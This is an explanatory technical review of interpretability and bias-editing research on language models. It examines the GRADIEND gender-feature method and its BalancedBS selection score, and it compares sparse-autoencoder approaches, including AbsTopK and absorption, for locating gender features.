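| Model | Correlation in runs 1, 2 and 3, neutral words included | Average difference in h between runs | Gendered words other than "he" and "she" |
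|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 0.713, 0.076, 0.706 | 0.373 | Separated, less clearly |
| BERT, larger | 0.621, 0.622, 0.660 | 0.117 | Separated, less clearly |
| DistilBERT | 0.939, 0.862, 0.860 | 0.179 | Separated, less clearly |
| RoBERTa | 0.964, 0.977, 0.953 | 0.024 | Little separation |
| GPT-2 | 0.984, 0.985, 0.984 | 0.006 | Weakly separated |
| LLaMA | 0.981, 0.983, 0.983 | 0.004 | Weakly separated |
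| LLaMA, instruction-tuned | 0.977, 0.976, 0.977 | 0.004 | Weakly separated, shifted towards male |

For GPT-2 and the LLaMA models, the three runs produced practically the same encoder output. For the smaller BERT, the two successful runs had almost equal correlations, but their values for the same input differed by 0.21 on average. DistilBERT's second and third runs also had nearly identical correlations, but their values differed by 0.26. Drechsel and Herbold found that DistilBERT's runs varied mainly on neutral inputs, where training does little to constrain h.

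Two runs with the same score can therefore learn different features, at least outside the pronoun cases. Close agreement in h also doesn't establish that the runs learned the same W_d, because the comparison covers only the encoder.

### Comparison with other features

Even a stable encoder that transfers to new gendered words might respond to something besides gender. In the package paper, Drechsel and Herbold ran the broadest check so far, training 45 features on a multilingual version of BERT. Each feature contrasts two classes, such as "he" and "she", two religions, positive and negative adjectives, or two German articles.

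They compared the features in two ways. First, they used the package to count the weights that features shared among the 1,000 most affected. Features from the same family, such as two contrasts between German articles, often shared a substantial part of these weights. Features from different families mostly shared fewer, although race and religion overlapped more than most. This is mild evidence that gender has weights of its own. But a few weights may affect almost any prediction, so some overlap between unrelated features is expected, and nobody measured how much.

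The second method, cross-encoding, feeds one feature's encoder with gradients from another feature's examples. For a class i, such as "she", and a class j, such as German feminine articles, the score is:

M(i, j) = average over all features G that include class i of [s_G(i) × μ_G(j)]

Here μ_G(j) is the mean h that G's encoder gives to examples of class j, and s_G(i) is +1 or −1, chosen so that positive values point towards class i. Suppose the encoder for "she" and "he" gave German feminine articles an average h of 0.3, with female as the positive end. Feminine articles would then score 0.3 for "she" and −0.3 for "he".

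Drechsel and Herbold found that English pronoun gender was associated with German masculine and feminine articles in some cases. They take this as a sign that the model does not fully separate social gender from grammatical gender. The German word for "table" is masculine and the word for "lamp" is feminine, so a feature that responds to grammatical gender represents more than the gender of people.

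An encoder that responded only to the gender of people could still show some association with the articles, because many masculine German nouns refer to men and many feminine ones to women. The test used German sentences from Wikipedia without separating nouns for people from nouns for objects. Testing only nouns for objects would help to settle whether this explains the association.

Drechsel and Herbold present these associations as hypotheses because they had no null controls. A null control would show how large an association can arise by chance, using a feature trained on randomly assigned labels or on a contrast with no plausible link to gender. The scores varied little between training runs, but a chance resemblance between two features could be just as stable. The multilingual model is also not one of the seven models in the gender experiments, so those models may not mix social and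 grammatical gender as it does.

### Rules, memorised words and German articles

The German article study tests more strictly whether a GRADIEND feature stands for a concept or for a pair of words. German uses the same article for different combinations of gender and case. "Der" marks a masculine subject, as in "der Mann" (the man), but also a feminine noun in the genitive or dative, as in "das Auto der Frau" (the woman's car). Drechsel and colleagues could therefore train a feature on one grammatical use of two articles and look for effects on their other uses.

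The encoders learned their assigned contrasts. Correlations with the expected values (including 0 for the other uses) were above 0.9 for most contrasts in the two smaller German BERT-type models. They were between 0.5 and 0.75 in the multilingual models and a German GPT-2. However, the encoders of the BERT-type models often gave the same sign when the same two articles were swapped in a different grammatical setting. They seemed to respond more to the swap from "der" to "die" than to the grammatical reason for it.

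Changing the models led to a similar pattern. One feature covered "der" and "die" for feminine nouns in the genitive and accusative. Drechsel and colleagues used it to push a German BERT from "der" towards "die" and measured the average probability of "die" at gaps where "der" was correct:

| Sentences | Rise in the probability of "die", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Feminine genitive, part of the trained contrast | 1.85 |
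| Feminine dative | 1.40 |
| Masculine subject | 0.66 |

The edit also made "die" more likely in "der Mann", where a rule about feminine genitives does not apply. These shifts are small because Drechsel and colleagues allowed the edits to reduce general language ability by only 1%. In other contrasts, the changes partly followed grammatical rules. LLaMA, the largest model, showed less spillover into unrelated cases in one contrast, which the researchers treat as a tentative sign that larger models memorise less.

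Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 most affected weights. Among features for the same two articles, the most similar pair shared between 75% and 90% of these weights, averaged over the six models. In a control group of features that covered four grammatical settings with four different articles, the figure was 38.9%. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between words and contexts, rather than choosing articles purely by rule.

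The overlap is weaker evidence for memorisation than the spillover. GRADIEND learns from the difference between two words' scores, so every feature for "der" and "die" involves weights that raise one word's score and lower the other's. Two such features would therefore share many weights whether the model chose between the words by rule or from memory. The control group used different articles, so it cannot separate this effect from memorisation. Drechsel and colleagues also acknowledge that a single direction may miss rules that a model applies differently across contexts. In a hand check, only 82% of the automatic grammar labels were correct.

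The German study still gives a reason for caution about English gender. Its effects spread to other uses of the same articles even though training included zero-difference examples as a safeguard. The English gender features were trained without that safeguard. RoBERTa's result also fits the German pattern, since its feature worked for the trained words but barely transferred to others with the same meaning.

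### Whether "monosemantic" is the right word

Drechsel and Herbold dropped the word "monosemantic" from both the paper's title and its abstract. The abstract of the 2025 preprint described "a single monosemantic feature neuron encoding gender information", but the ICLR 2026 abstract refers only to "a feature neuron".

GRADIEND trains a single unit on a single contrast, so the unit will separate the two sides of that contrast if training succeeds. The correlations above 0.9 therefore show that training worked, but not that the unit is monosemantic. It could still respond to things other than the contrast, because the loss depends only on sentences with a gap for "he" or "she".

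The encoder's output h is 0 only when W_e · g = −b_e. A monosemantic encoder would have to come close to this for every gradient g unrelated to gender. The results on neutral words suggest that GPT-2 and the LLaMA models come close for ordinary words, but the two BERT models do not.

The feature could have a second meaning even if the average size of h on neutral words is close to 0. If h were +1 for 1% of neutral words, perhaps those about a particular topic, and 0 for the rest, its average size would be only 0.01. Finding such a topic requires looking at the neutral words with the highest and lowest values of h, or testing many other contrasts, as in the multilingual comparison, and adding null controls.

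These encoder tests, like the training data, cover only factual gender. Evidence on whether the same direction also captures gender stereotypes has to come from how the model behaves after Drechsel and Herbold change its weights.

On the current evidence, "gender-related" fairly describes the features in the BERTs and DistilBERT, which respond to family words but also to neutral ones. RoBERTa has a feature for "he" and "she". GPT-2 and LLaMA have very stable features that barely respond to neutral words, but they also respond weakly to "woman" and "man", so it is unclear how much of gender they cover.

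## Rewriting the weights and choosing how strong the change should be

To edit a language model, Drechsel and Herbold choose a feature value h, multiply the decoder's output for it by an edit strength, α, and add the result to the old weights:

new weights = old weights + α · dec(h)

The encoder plays no part, because h is now a setting to choose along with α.

### What the two settings control

Since dec(h) = h · W_d + b_d, the change to the weights is:

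α · dec(h) = αh · W_d + α · b_d

Every edit therefore combines the same two lists, W_d scaled by αh and the constant term b_d scaled by α. An edit can also use values of h outside the encoder's range. Raising h from 1 to 10 makes the W_d part ten times as large and leaves the b_d part unchanged.

Reversing the signs of both h and α changes the edit from αh · W_d + α · b_d to αh · W_d − α · b_d. The W_d term stays the same, so the two edits differ by exactly 2α · b_d. In the three-weight example above, the first entries of W_d and b_d are about 1.45 and −0.03. The first weight therefore rises by 0.0142 with h = 1 and α = 0.01, and by 0.0148 with h = −1 and α = −0.01. The two edited models are nearly identical whenever b_d is small compared with h · W_d. At h = 0, only the b_d term remains, so reversing the sign of α reverses the whole edit.

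Drechsel and Herbold found that giving h and α the same sign pushes a model towards male names, while opposite signs push it towards female ones, even though positive h stands for female. For a sentence about Alice, the decoder approximates the gradient of L(she) − L(he). Training would subtract this gradient to favour "she", but an edit with a positive α adds it, which favours "he".

### How BalancedBS ranks the edited models

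Drechsel and Herbold tried 15 feature values and 16 edit strengths, which gave 240 edited versions of each language model. To choose among them, they had GPT-4o write 500 sentences with a gender stereotype and a gap for a first name, such as "My friend, [NAME], loves taking care of babies" and "My friend, [NAME], is probably into video games". For GPT-2 and the base LLaMA model, they rephrased the sentences so that the name comes last, as in "The person, who loves taking care of babies, has the first name".

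For each sentence t, the female probability, P_t(F), is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to all single-token names, each multiplied by the share of people with that name who are female. The male probability, P_t(M), uses the male share instead. A name like Skyler, which is 37.3% female in the name data, counts partly towards both.

A language score measures how well an edited model still handles ordinary language. For BERT and its relatives, it is the share of hidden tokens that the model predicts correctly in 10,000 sentences without names or gendered words. For GPT-2 and LLaMA, it is 1/(1 + perplexity) on 1,000 such sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower perplexity means a higher score.

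BalancedBS combines these quantities:

BalancedBS = language score × average over t of [(1 − |P_t(F) − P_t(M)|) × (P_t(F) + P_t(M))]

The first factor in the square brackets is highest when the two genders are equally likely. The second is meant to exclude models that achieve balance by hardly predicting names. For example, if a sentence has a female probability of 0.6, a male probability of 0.3 and a language score of 0.5, the gap is 0.3 and the total is 0.9, so the result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315.

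The second factor has a side effect. If p is the larger of the two probabilities and q the smaller, the expression in the brackets can be rewritten as:

(1 − p + q)(p + q) = p(1 − p) + q(1 + q)

The term p(1 − p) grows until p reaches one half, so below that point, making the favoured gender more likely improves the score. With q fixed at 0.1, raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the bracket from 0.20 to 0.35, although the two genders have gone from equally likely to a ratio of four to one.

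This matters for GPT-2, which rarely predicts a name in these sentences. Before editing, its female and male probabilities averaged 0.028 and 0.089. In the edited version with the best BalancedBS, they averaged 0.172 and 0.130. The total probability of names rose by a factor of 2.6, as did BalancedBS, from 0.012 to 0.031, so nearly all of the gain came from predicting names more often. The balance also improved, from about 3:1 in favour of men to 1.3:1 in favour of women, but this barely affected the score.

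### BERT's best edit does not use the feature value

For the smaller BERT, BalancedBS was highest at h = 0 and α = 0.01, where it rose from 0.322 to 0.363. The average female probability rose from 0.413 to 0.424, and the average male probability fell from 0.538 to 0.494. Three-quarters of the probability lost by male names went to words outside the list of names. The language score fell from 0.496 to 0.491.

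These averages make the edit look smaller than it was. The published figures also allow an estimate of the typical gap within a sentence, giving more weight to sentences where the model is likely to predict a name:

average gap = 1 − BalancedBS / (language score × [P(F) + P(M)])

Here P(F) and P(M) are the averages over all 500 sentences. For BERT, the average gap fell from about 0.32 to 0.19. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other models.

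| Model | Selected h and α | Female and male probability before | Female and male probability after | Language score | BalancedBS | Average gap within a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 0 and 0.01 | 0.413, 0.538 | 0.424, 0.494 | 0.496 to 0.491 | 0.322 to 0.363 | 0.32 to 0.19 |
| BERT, larger | −0.2 and 0.05 | 0.432, 0.534 | 0.461, 0.434 | 0.511 to 0.486 | 0.280 to 0.397 | 0.43 to 0.09 |
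| DistilBERT | −1 and 0.0005 | 0.307, 0.361 | 0.358, 0.320 | 0.392 to 0.386 | 0.230 to 0.231 | 0.12 to 0.12 |
| RoBERTa | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.555, 0.404 | 0.402, 0.499 | 0.573 to 0.560 | 0.208 to 0.354 | 0.62 to 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | −0.6 and 0.1 | 0.028, 0.089 | 0.172, 0.130 | 0.107 to 0.106 | 0.012 to 0.031 | Below 0.1 both times |
| LLaMA | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.111, 0.162 | 0.109, 0.174 | 0.095 to 0.104 | 0.022 to 0.027 | 0.15 to 0.08 |
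| LLaMA, instruction-tuned | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.397, 0.399 | 0.147, 0.587 | 0.073 to 0.086 | 0.021 to 0.035 | 0.64 to 0.45 |

With h = 0, the W_d term disappears and BERT's edit is 0.01 · b_d, which doesn't move the weights along the learned gender feature. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that the constant term alone learned a suitable direction for debiasing, but they don't explain why.

The training loss probably explains this. If h averages roughly 0 over the training sentences, the error is lowest when b_d equals the average gradient difference. The order of subtraction reverses for sentences about men, so the gradient differences for a weight that favours "she" over "he" in every sentence have opposite signs in the female and male groups and mostly cancel, while those for a weight that favours whichever pronoun matches the name have the same sign and remain. Adding b_d with a positive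 α should therefore weaken the match between the context and the predicted gender without pushing the model strongly towards either gender. BERT's figures fit this explanation, since the gaps within sentences shrank considerably while the averages moved little.

The signs of α in the table are also consistent with b_d making a difference. If it made none, reversing both settings would give an equally good edit, so positive and negative values of α should be selected about equally often. All seven selected edits have a positive α. If the signs were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 128, though the models are related and DistilBERT's improvement is negligible.

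The cancellation isn't always complete. For DistilBERT, an edit with h = 0 and α = −0.05 lowered the female probability from 0.307 to 0.036 and raised the male probability from 0.361 to 0.599. The constant term in this edit clearly has a strong effect on gender itself, possibly because sentences about men produced larger gradients than sentences about women.

BERT's result therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Drechsel and Herbold set out to test, that a gender feature can be used to change a model's bias. GRADIEND produced a useful debiasing direction for BERT, but the selected edit would have been the same whatever W_d contained. It's also unclear whether finding this direction requires an encoder. If the explanation above is right, averaging the gradient differences would produce nearly the same list without training GRADIEND.

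The current Python package lets users build an edit from b_d alone, W_d alone or the full decoder, according to aieng-lab's *DecoderEvaluator*. Running all three on the seven models, along with the plain average, would show how much the feature contributes to debiasing. A direction that weakens the match between names and pronouns may also weaken the model's knowledge of factual gender, which BalancedBS doesn't measure.

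### How the score can rise while the balance gets worse

Before editing, the instruction-tuned LLaMA's average female and male probabilities were almost equal, at 0.397 and 0.399. The edit selected using BalancedBS changed them to 0.147 and 0.587, making male names about four times as likely as female ones, yet BalancedBS rose from 0.021 to 0.035.

The same result appears with two invented sentences. Before editing, the model assigns a high probability to a woman in one and to a man in the other. After editing, it assigns a moderately high probability to a man in both. The last two columns give the value of the expression in brackets.

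| Sentence | Female and male probability before | Female and male probability after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loves taking care of babies" | 0.72, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.59 | 0.36 × 0.80 = 0.288 | 0.56 × 0.74 = 0.414 |
| "Is probably into video games" | 0.08, 0.72 | 0.15, 0.59 | 0.36 × 0.80 = 0.288 | 0.56 × 0.74 = 0.414 |
| Average | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.59 | 0.288 | 0.414 |

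Multiplying by the model's actual language scores, 0.073 before and 0.086 after, gives 0.021 and 0.036. BalancedBS averages the size of each sentence's gap and ignores its direction, so two large gaps in opposite directions count as worse than two medium gaps in the same direction.

This choice is defensible because a score based only on overall averages would have rated the original model as unbiased, although it apparently relied heavily on stereotypes in individual sentences. But BalancedBS has no term for the overall balance, so it can't detect when an edit replaces a set of stereotypes with a general preference for men. The actual average gap after editing is about 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 difference between the overall probabilities, as one would expect if nearly every sentence now leans male. This doesn't prove that the stereotypes are gone, because some sentences could lean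 male much more than others.

An 18% rise in the language score also contributed. The other terms in BalancedBS are multiplied by this score, so the rise increased BalancedBS by 18% for a reason unrelated to gender. The base LLaMA model shows the same pattern more mildly. Its language score rose by 9% and its average gap within sentences fell, but its overall gap widened from 0.051 to 0.065 in favour of men.

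### Models made biased on purpose

Drechsel and Herbold used the same 240 edits to look for strongly biased versions of each model. To find female-biased versions, they replaced the bracketed term in BalancedBS with (1 − P_t(M)) × P_t(F), which is highest when female names are very likely and male names very unlikely. They called this score FemaleBS and swapped the genders to get MaleBS.

For the smaller BERT, setting h = 1 and α = −0.01 raised the average female probability to 0.948 and lowered the male probability to 0.034. Changing h to −1 with the same α gave a female probability of 0.031 and a male probability of 0.940. The language score was 0.490 in both cases, almost the same as for the debiased version. Because the two edits contain the same amount of b_d and differ only in the sign of the W_d part, they are good evidence that the learned feature controls the gender of the names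 BERT predicts, even though BERT's debiasing edit doesn't use that feature.

Drechsel and Herbold conclude that biasing a model is easier than debiasing it. BalancedBS and FemaleBS can't exceed the language score, which limits how much an edit can raise them. Debiasing BERT closed about 24% of the gap between its original BalancedBS and its original language score, while the female-biased edit closed about 88% of the corresponding gap for FemaleBS.

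Odds help to explain the difference. Suppose that moving along W_d multiplies the odds of a female name by the same factor in every sentence. In the invented example, these odds start at 9 to 1 for the babies sentence and 1 to 9 for the video games sentence. Multiplying both by 100 gives 900 to 1 and about 11 to 1, so both sentences strongly favour a female name. No single factor can bring both to 1 to 1, since dividing by 9 balances the babies sentence but takes the other to 1 to 81. Debiasing therefore has to move different sentences in opposite directions, while biasing can push them all the same way and has no target to overshoot.

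For some models, the labels "debiased" and "biased" don't match the results. The GPT-2 version with the highest MaleBS had a female probability of 0.123 and a male probability of 0.130, which is closer to overall balance than the version selected as debiased. MaleBS also rises when a model predicts more names, and the original GPT-2 predicted so few that this increase affected the score more than the balance between male and female names did.

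The instruction-tuned LLaMA is more worrying because its debiased version is about as male-biased as its deliberately male-biased one. The debiased version had a female probability of 0.147 and a male probability of 0.587, compared with 0.116 and 0.569 for the male-biased version, and their MaleBS scores were 0.043 and 0.044. Anyone using the debiased model to suggest names would get mostly male ones. The debiasing edit used h = 0.4 and α = 0.5, and the male-biased edit used h = −2 and α = −0.1. Since αh is 0.2 in both cases, the two edits push equally far in the male direction along the gender feature and differ only in the amount of b_d.

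### Checks for choosing an edit

Both problems with BalancedBS are fairly easy to fix. For each sentence, one can compute the female share, P_t(F)/(P_t(F) + P_t(M)), which doesn't rise merely because the model predicts more names. GPT-4o also labelled each of the 500 sentences as stereotypically male or female. These labels, which Drechsel and Herbold didn't use, make it possible to separate stereotyping from a general preference for one gender. The difference between the two groups' average female shares measures stereotyping, and the midpoint of those averages measures overall balance.

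In the invented example, the female shares before editing are 0.9 and 0.1, so the difference is 0.8 and the midpoint is 0.5. After editing, both shares are about 0.2, so the difference improves to about 0, but the midpoint falls to about 0.2. A reasonable rule would be to reject any edit that moves the midpoint further from 0.5, then choose the remaining edit with the smallest difference. The individual sentences with the largest gaps would still be worth checking, because group averages can hide them.

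The quality of the midpoint depends on the selection of sentences. RoBERTa predicted more female than male names before editing. This surprised Drechsel and Herbold, who suspect that the 500 sentences may be less balanced than they intended. A few very strong female stereotypes could move the midpoint even if the two groups were the same size.

The Python package offers an alternative to multiplying by the language score. By default, according to aieng-lab, it considers only edits that keep at least 99% of the original language score, then picks the one with the largest effect. Under this rule, an improvement in language ability can't compensate for worse gender balance. The settings selected for the larger BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa would all miss the 99% threshold, since their language scores fell by 4.9%, 1.5% and 2.3%. If no edit meets the threshold, the package returns the one with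 the smallest edit strength, so users should check that the selected edit met it.

Without a separate neutral dataset, the package reuses the feature's own sentences for the language score and ignores the target words when it computes perplexity. aieng-lab recommends supplying text unrelated to the feature.

The package's default search is also designed to strengthen one class, such as "they", rather than to balance two. It usually tries only h = −1 and h = 1, with positive edit strengths. To look for a debiased model, a user has to supply a suitable score and should add h = 0, the setting that worked best for BERT. Users can choose the settings by hand, but aieng-lab warns that the edit may then be too strong or too weak, or may harm other classes.

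Drechsel and Herbold selected the best of 240 edits using the same 500 sentences that produced the before-and-after figures above. The best-scoring of many candidates usually looks somewhat better than it is, because chance affects the scores. This effect could easily explain DistilBERT's rise in BalancedBS from 0.230 to 0.231, but it is unlikely to explain all of RoBERTa's rise from 0.208 to 0.354. StereoSet and SEAT later provide separate tests of the selected models, but they can't show whether another setting would have been better.

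One solution is to choose h and α on half of the sentences and report the results on the other half, but a random split would leave very similar sentences in both halves. GPT-4o sorted its sentences into ten categories, including professions, hobbies and family roles, so a stricter test would be to choose the settings on some categories and measure the effect on the rest.

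## Finding gender features with a sparse autoencoder

GRADIEND learns one number for a contrast that a researcher has chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of units, called latents, from a model's activations on ordinary text, without a predefined contrast. Researchers then search these latents for the ones related to gender.

### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction error

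A sparse autoencoder is usually trained on vectors from one place in a model, such as the vector x that a particular layer outputs at each token. Like GRADIEND, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its middle layer is very wide. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trained autoencoders with 16 latents for each entry in the input vector, which makes 12,288 latents for one layer of GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries.

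The encoder computes a list of latent activations, z:

z = σ(W · x + b_e)

Each row of W belongs to one latent, and its product with x measures how well x matches that latent. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. There are three common ways of doing this:

- **Penalty:** Negative values become zero, and the training loss includes λ times the sum of the latent activations (an L1 penalty), so every active latent has a cost.
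- **Threshold:** A function called JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.
- **Top-k:** Only the k largest values remain. For GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues used k = 76, or about 0.6% of the latents.

The decoder rebuilds the original vector from the active latents:

x̂ = D · z + b

Each column of D is a latent's decoder direction, and the latent adds its activation times that direction to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, D and the constants b_e and b to minimize ½‖x − x̂‖² plus the penalty, if there is one. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

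The loss contains nothing about gender or any other concept. The hope is that latents will come to represent single concepts because each piece of text involves only a few concepts, so describing its activations with one latent per concept gives the lowest loss.

### Rebuilding an activation from two latents

Suppose that a model's activations had only three entries and that an autoencoder had learned four latents with these decoder directions:

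- female: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- male: (−0.8, −0.6, 0)
- medicine: (0, 0, 1)
- sport: (0.6, −0.8, 0)

At the last word of "The nurse said that she", the model computes x = (1.66, 1.12, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder's rows equal the decoder directions and let both constants be zero. The products are then 2 for female, −2 for male, 1 for medicine and 0.1 for sport. Top-k with k = 2 keeps female and medicine, and the decoder returns:

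x̂ = 2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2, 1)

The reconstruction error is (0.06, −0.08, 0), which is the small sport contribution that top-k discarded. Its squared length is 0.01.

With a penalty of λ = 0.15 instead, the loss is lowest when each activation is 0.15 below its product. Female falls to 1.85, medicine to 0.85 and sport to zero, and the squared error rises to 0.055. The penalty therefore understates the strength of every active latent. A threshold of 0.15 would remove sport without weakening the other two.

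Errors in real models can be far more serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but any gender information left in the error isn't in the latents, so searching them can't find it.

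### How researchers pick out the gender latents

One approach is to compare sentences that differ only in gender. Zhu and colleagues generated pairs in which "man" replaced "woman" and looked at how the latents changed. For latent j, a simple score is the average of z_j on the female versions minus its average on the male versions. In the example above, changing "she" to "he" might lower the female latent from 2 to 0 and raise the male latent from 0 to 2, while the medicine latent stays at 1.

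The medicine latent scores zero, although it may contribute to the bias. If it raises the probability of "she" after "nurse", it does so whichever pronoun the sentence already contains. Swapping pronouns therefore mostly finds latents for factual gender. It can also find latents that respond to the words "she" and "he" themselves, as RoBERTa's GRADIEND feature did, and latents whose activations differ between the sentences without affecting the model's predictions.

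Ranking latents by their effect on an output avoids some of these problems. A researcher chooses a quantity m, such as the score of "she" minus the score of "he", and estimates each latent's contribution to it:

contribution of latent j ≈ (z_j − z′_j) × ∂m/∂z_j

Here z′_j is the latent's activation on the swapped sentence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use scores of this kind to find the units that decide between singular and plural verbs. They also set z′_j to zero, which removes the need for a swapped sentence. To study stereotypes, a researcher can then take "The nurse said that" alone and find which latents favour "she". A medicine latent with a stereotyped effect would now show up.

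The result still depends on the choice of m, since a latent that leads the model to describe women as "emotional" may have no effect on pronouns. The gradient also estimates the effect of a small change, while switching a latent off is a large one. If either of two latents is enough to produce "she", the gradient for both may be close to zero, and removing only one would change little. The estimate can therefore produce a shortlist, which must then be tested by switching off those latents and measuring the output.

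Researchers also read the texts that activate a latent most strongly. This can reveal that a supposed female latent responds only to characters in romantic fiction, which a score alone wouldn't show. But the strongest examples may not represent the weaker activations, and a unit's effect on the model's output can differ from what activates it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that helps to produce "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John". A gender latent could similarly go unnoticed if the texts that activate it had some other obvious theme.

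Searching so many latents also makes false positives likely. With 12,288 latents, a test that wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant ones would produce about 123 spurious gender latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis, uncorrected for its many comparisons, found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues warn that autoencoders, and even tests that intervene on a network, can yield plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Repeating the search with shuffled gender labels, and again on an untrained copy of the model, would show how many "gender latents" the procedure finds where there should be none.

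Even a correctly identified direction may not have a single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary decoder directions may have more consistent effects. An engineer still needs to test a gender latent at the strength they intend to use, and together with any other latents that will change at the same time.

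### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder may split the concept of gender across several latents. For example, there might be separate female latents for women's names, "she", female relatives and job titles such as "actress". Each may be interpretable, but an engineer who suppresses only the strongest will leave the others in place. Splitting also makes ranking less reliable, because each latent has only part of the total effect and may fall below the cut-off.

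In absorption, a general latent is inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific latent is active in its place. The example above shows why training can favour this. Suppose that the activations for "mother" are (1.6, 1.2, 1), and that the last entry stands for parenthood instead of medicine. The autoencoder can rebuild this vector exactly with female at 2 and parenthood at 1, for a penalty of 3λ, or with a single "mother" latent whose direction is (1.6, 1.2, 1) scaled to length 1. The single latent needs an activation of √5 ≈ 2.24, so the penalty falls to 2.24λ. Under top-k, using the single latent allows one more latent to be active.

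The female latent then does not activate on "mother". Suppressing it would leave the word's female meaning intact, and someone reading its activations might conclude that the model had not encoded any gender.

Absorption could also hide a stereotype. The incentive is weaker for "nurse" than for "mother", because nurses are not always women. But if the model's activations for "nurse" regularly include a female component, the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by building that component into the "nurse" direction. The bias would then be part of a profession latent that looks harmless to anyone reading the texts that activate it. An easy way to test this hypothesis is to measure how closely the decoder directions of job latents align with the difference between female and male activations.

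The standard test for absorption, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, starts by training a supervised classifier, or probe, to recognise a word's first letter from the activations, and identifying the main latents for each letter. The next step is to find words on which the probe succeeds but the main latents fail, and check whether another latent points in the probe's direction and accounts for enough of the signal (at least 40% in their settings). The same design would work for gender, with words like "mother", "actress" and "Alice" in place of words starting with a given letter.

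### Male and female as two latents or one

In the example above, the male direction is exactly the opposite of the female one. A single latent could cover both, with +2 for female and −2 for male, but ordinary autoencoders don't allow negative activations. Zhu and colleagues argue that this forces an autoencoder to split opposites such as male and female into two latents, or to lose one of them.

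AbsTopK, the version by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the k values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. With k = 1 and the four products 2, −2, 1 and 0.1, it could keep either the female or the male latent, since both carry the same information. One of the two would be redundant, so training could use it for something else. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

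AbsTopK was tested against top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders on GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, at two layers of each model. One of the six benchmark scores directly concerns gender. Part of that score comes from a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, and measures how much removing selected latents reduces the classifier's reliance on gender. AbsTopK had the best score at all eight layers. At one layer of Gemma, for example, it scored 0.27, against 0.20 and 0.22 for the other two.

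One of the two alternatives did better than AbsTopK in 7 of the 48 comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' results, although they say AbsTopK outperforms both across the entire set of tasks. On absorption, AbsTopK was ahead at six layers, tied at one and behind at one, mostly by small margins. The small margins make sense, because allowing negative values removes one cause of splitting but not the incentive to merge "female" with "mother".

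A latent with male at one end and female at the other also makes sense only if the model represents the two as opposites. If the model represents female as an addition to a male default, one latent for "female" may describe it better.

### An asymmetry in Gemma-2-2B

An informal post, *how is gender represented in Gemma-2-2B?*, found some evidence for such a default in a small Google model. It used attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to a prediction. Anthropic researchers described this method on the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output instead of its input.

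The two prompts were "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". The model mostly continued John's prompt with words like "man" or "boy" and Mary's with words like "woman" or "girl". The author took every feature that raised the activation of the output feature by at least 1.0 and calculated the share of the total that came from gender-related features. Excluding the part that the features couldn't explain, this share was 73.8% for "woman" and 28.8% for "man".

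The gender features also contributed 2.4 times as much to "woman" as to "man" in absolute terms. If both measures cover the same features, the total support for the two words was nearly equal, and features unrelated to gender contributed about 2.9 times as much to "man" as to "woman". Some of these features related to youth and others to people in general. So knowing that the sentence is about a young person seems to be almost enough for the model to predict "man".

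The steering results were consistent with this. Applying a factor of only −0.1 to the female-related features changed the output from "woman" to "man", but factors of −0.5 and −1.0 on the male-related features did not produce a female noun for John. With a factor of +0.5 on the male-related features, the model described John as "a young, energetic cat" rather than as more masculine.

The author infers that maleness is the default for people in this model, but describes the experiment as small. It covers one pair of names and one sentence, and "man" may be easier to produce because it also appears in many general expressions. Splitting could also exaggerate the difference, because the calculation would miss maleness features that each contributed less than 1.0, even if the model had many of them. The author also looked for defaults in German, French and Spanish, but commenters pointed out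 that words in some of the prompts already indicated the gender. For example, "ein junger" in German can only precede a masculine noun.

The names John and Mary determine the gender, so the percentages describe factual gender, not bias. They still matter for debiasing because, if the asymmetry is real, weakening male and female features equally would not make the model neutral and could make it more likely to assume that a person is a man.

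### Whether single neurons would do

All these problems come from the autoencoder, but the model's own neurons may not be a good substitute. In a University of California, Davis thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) tried to reduce stereotypes by switching neurons off, with very little success.

In the first experiment, D'Souza looked for neurons in GPT-2 that were more active on stereotyped completions than on anti-stereotyped or unrelated ones. D'Souza then switched off the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of three parts of the model, one at a time. The log-likelihood of the stereotyped completion fell by 0.03% or less on average, and it rose in 41% to 51% of cases.

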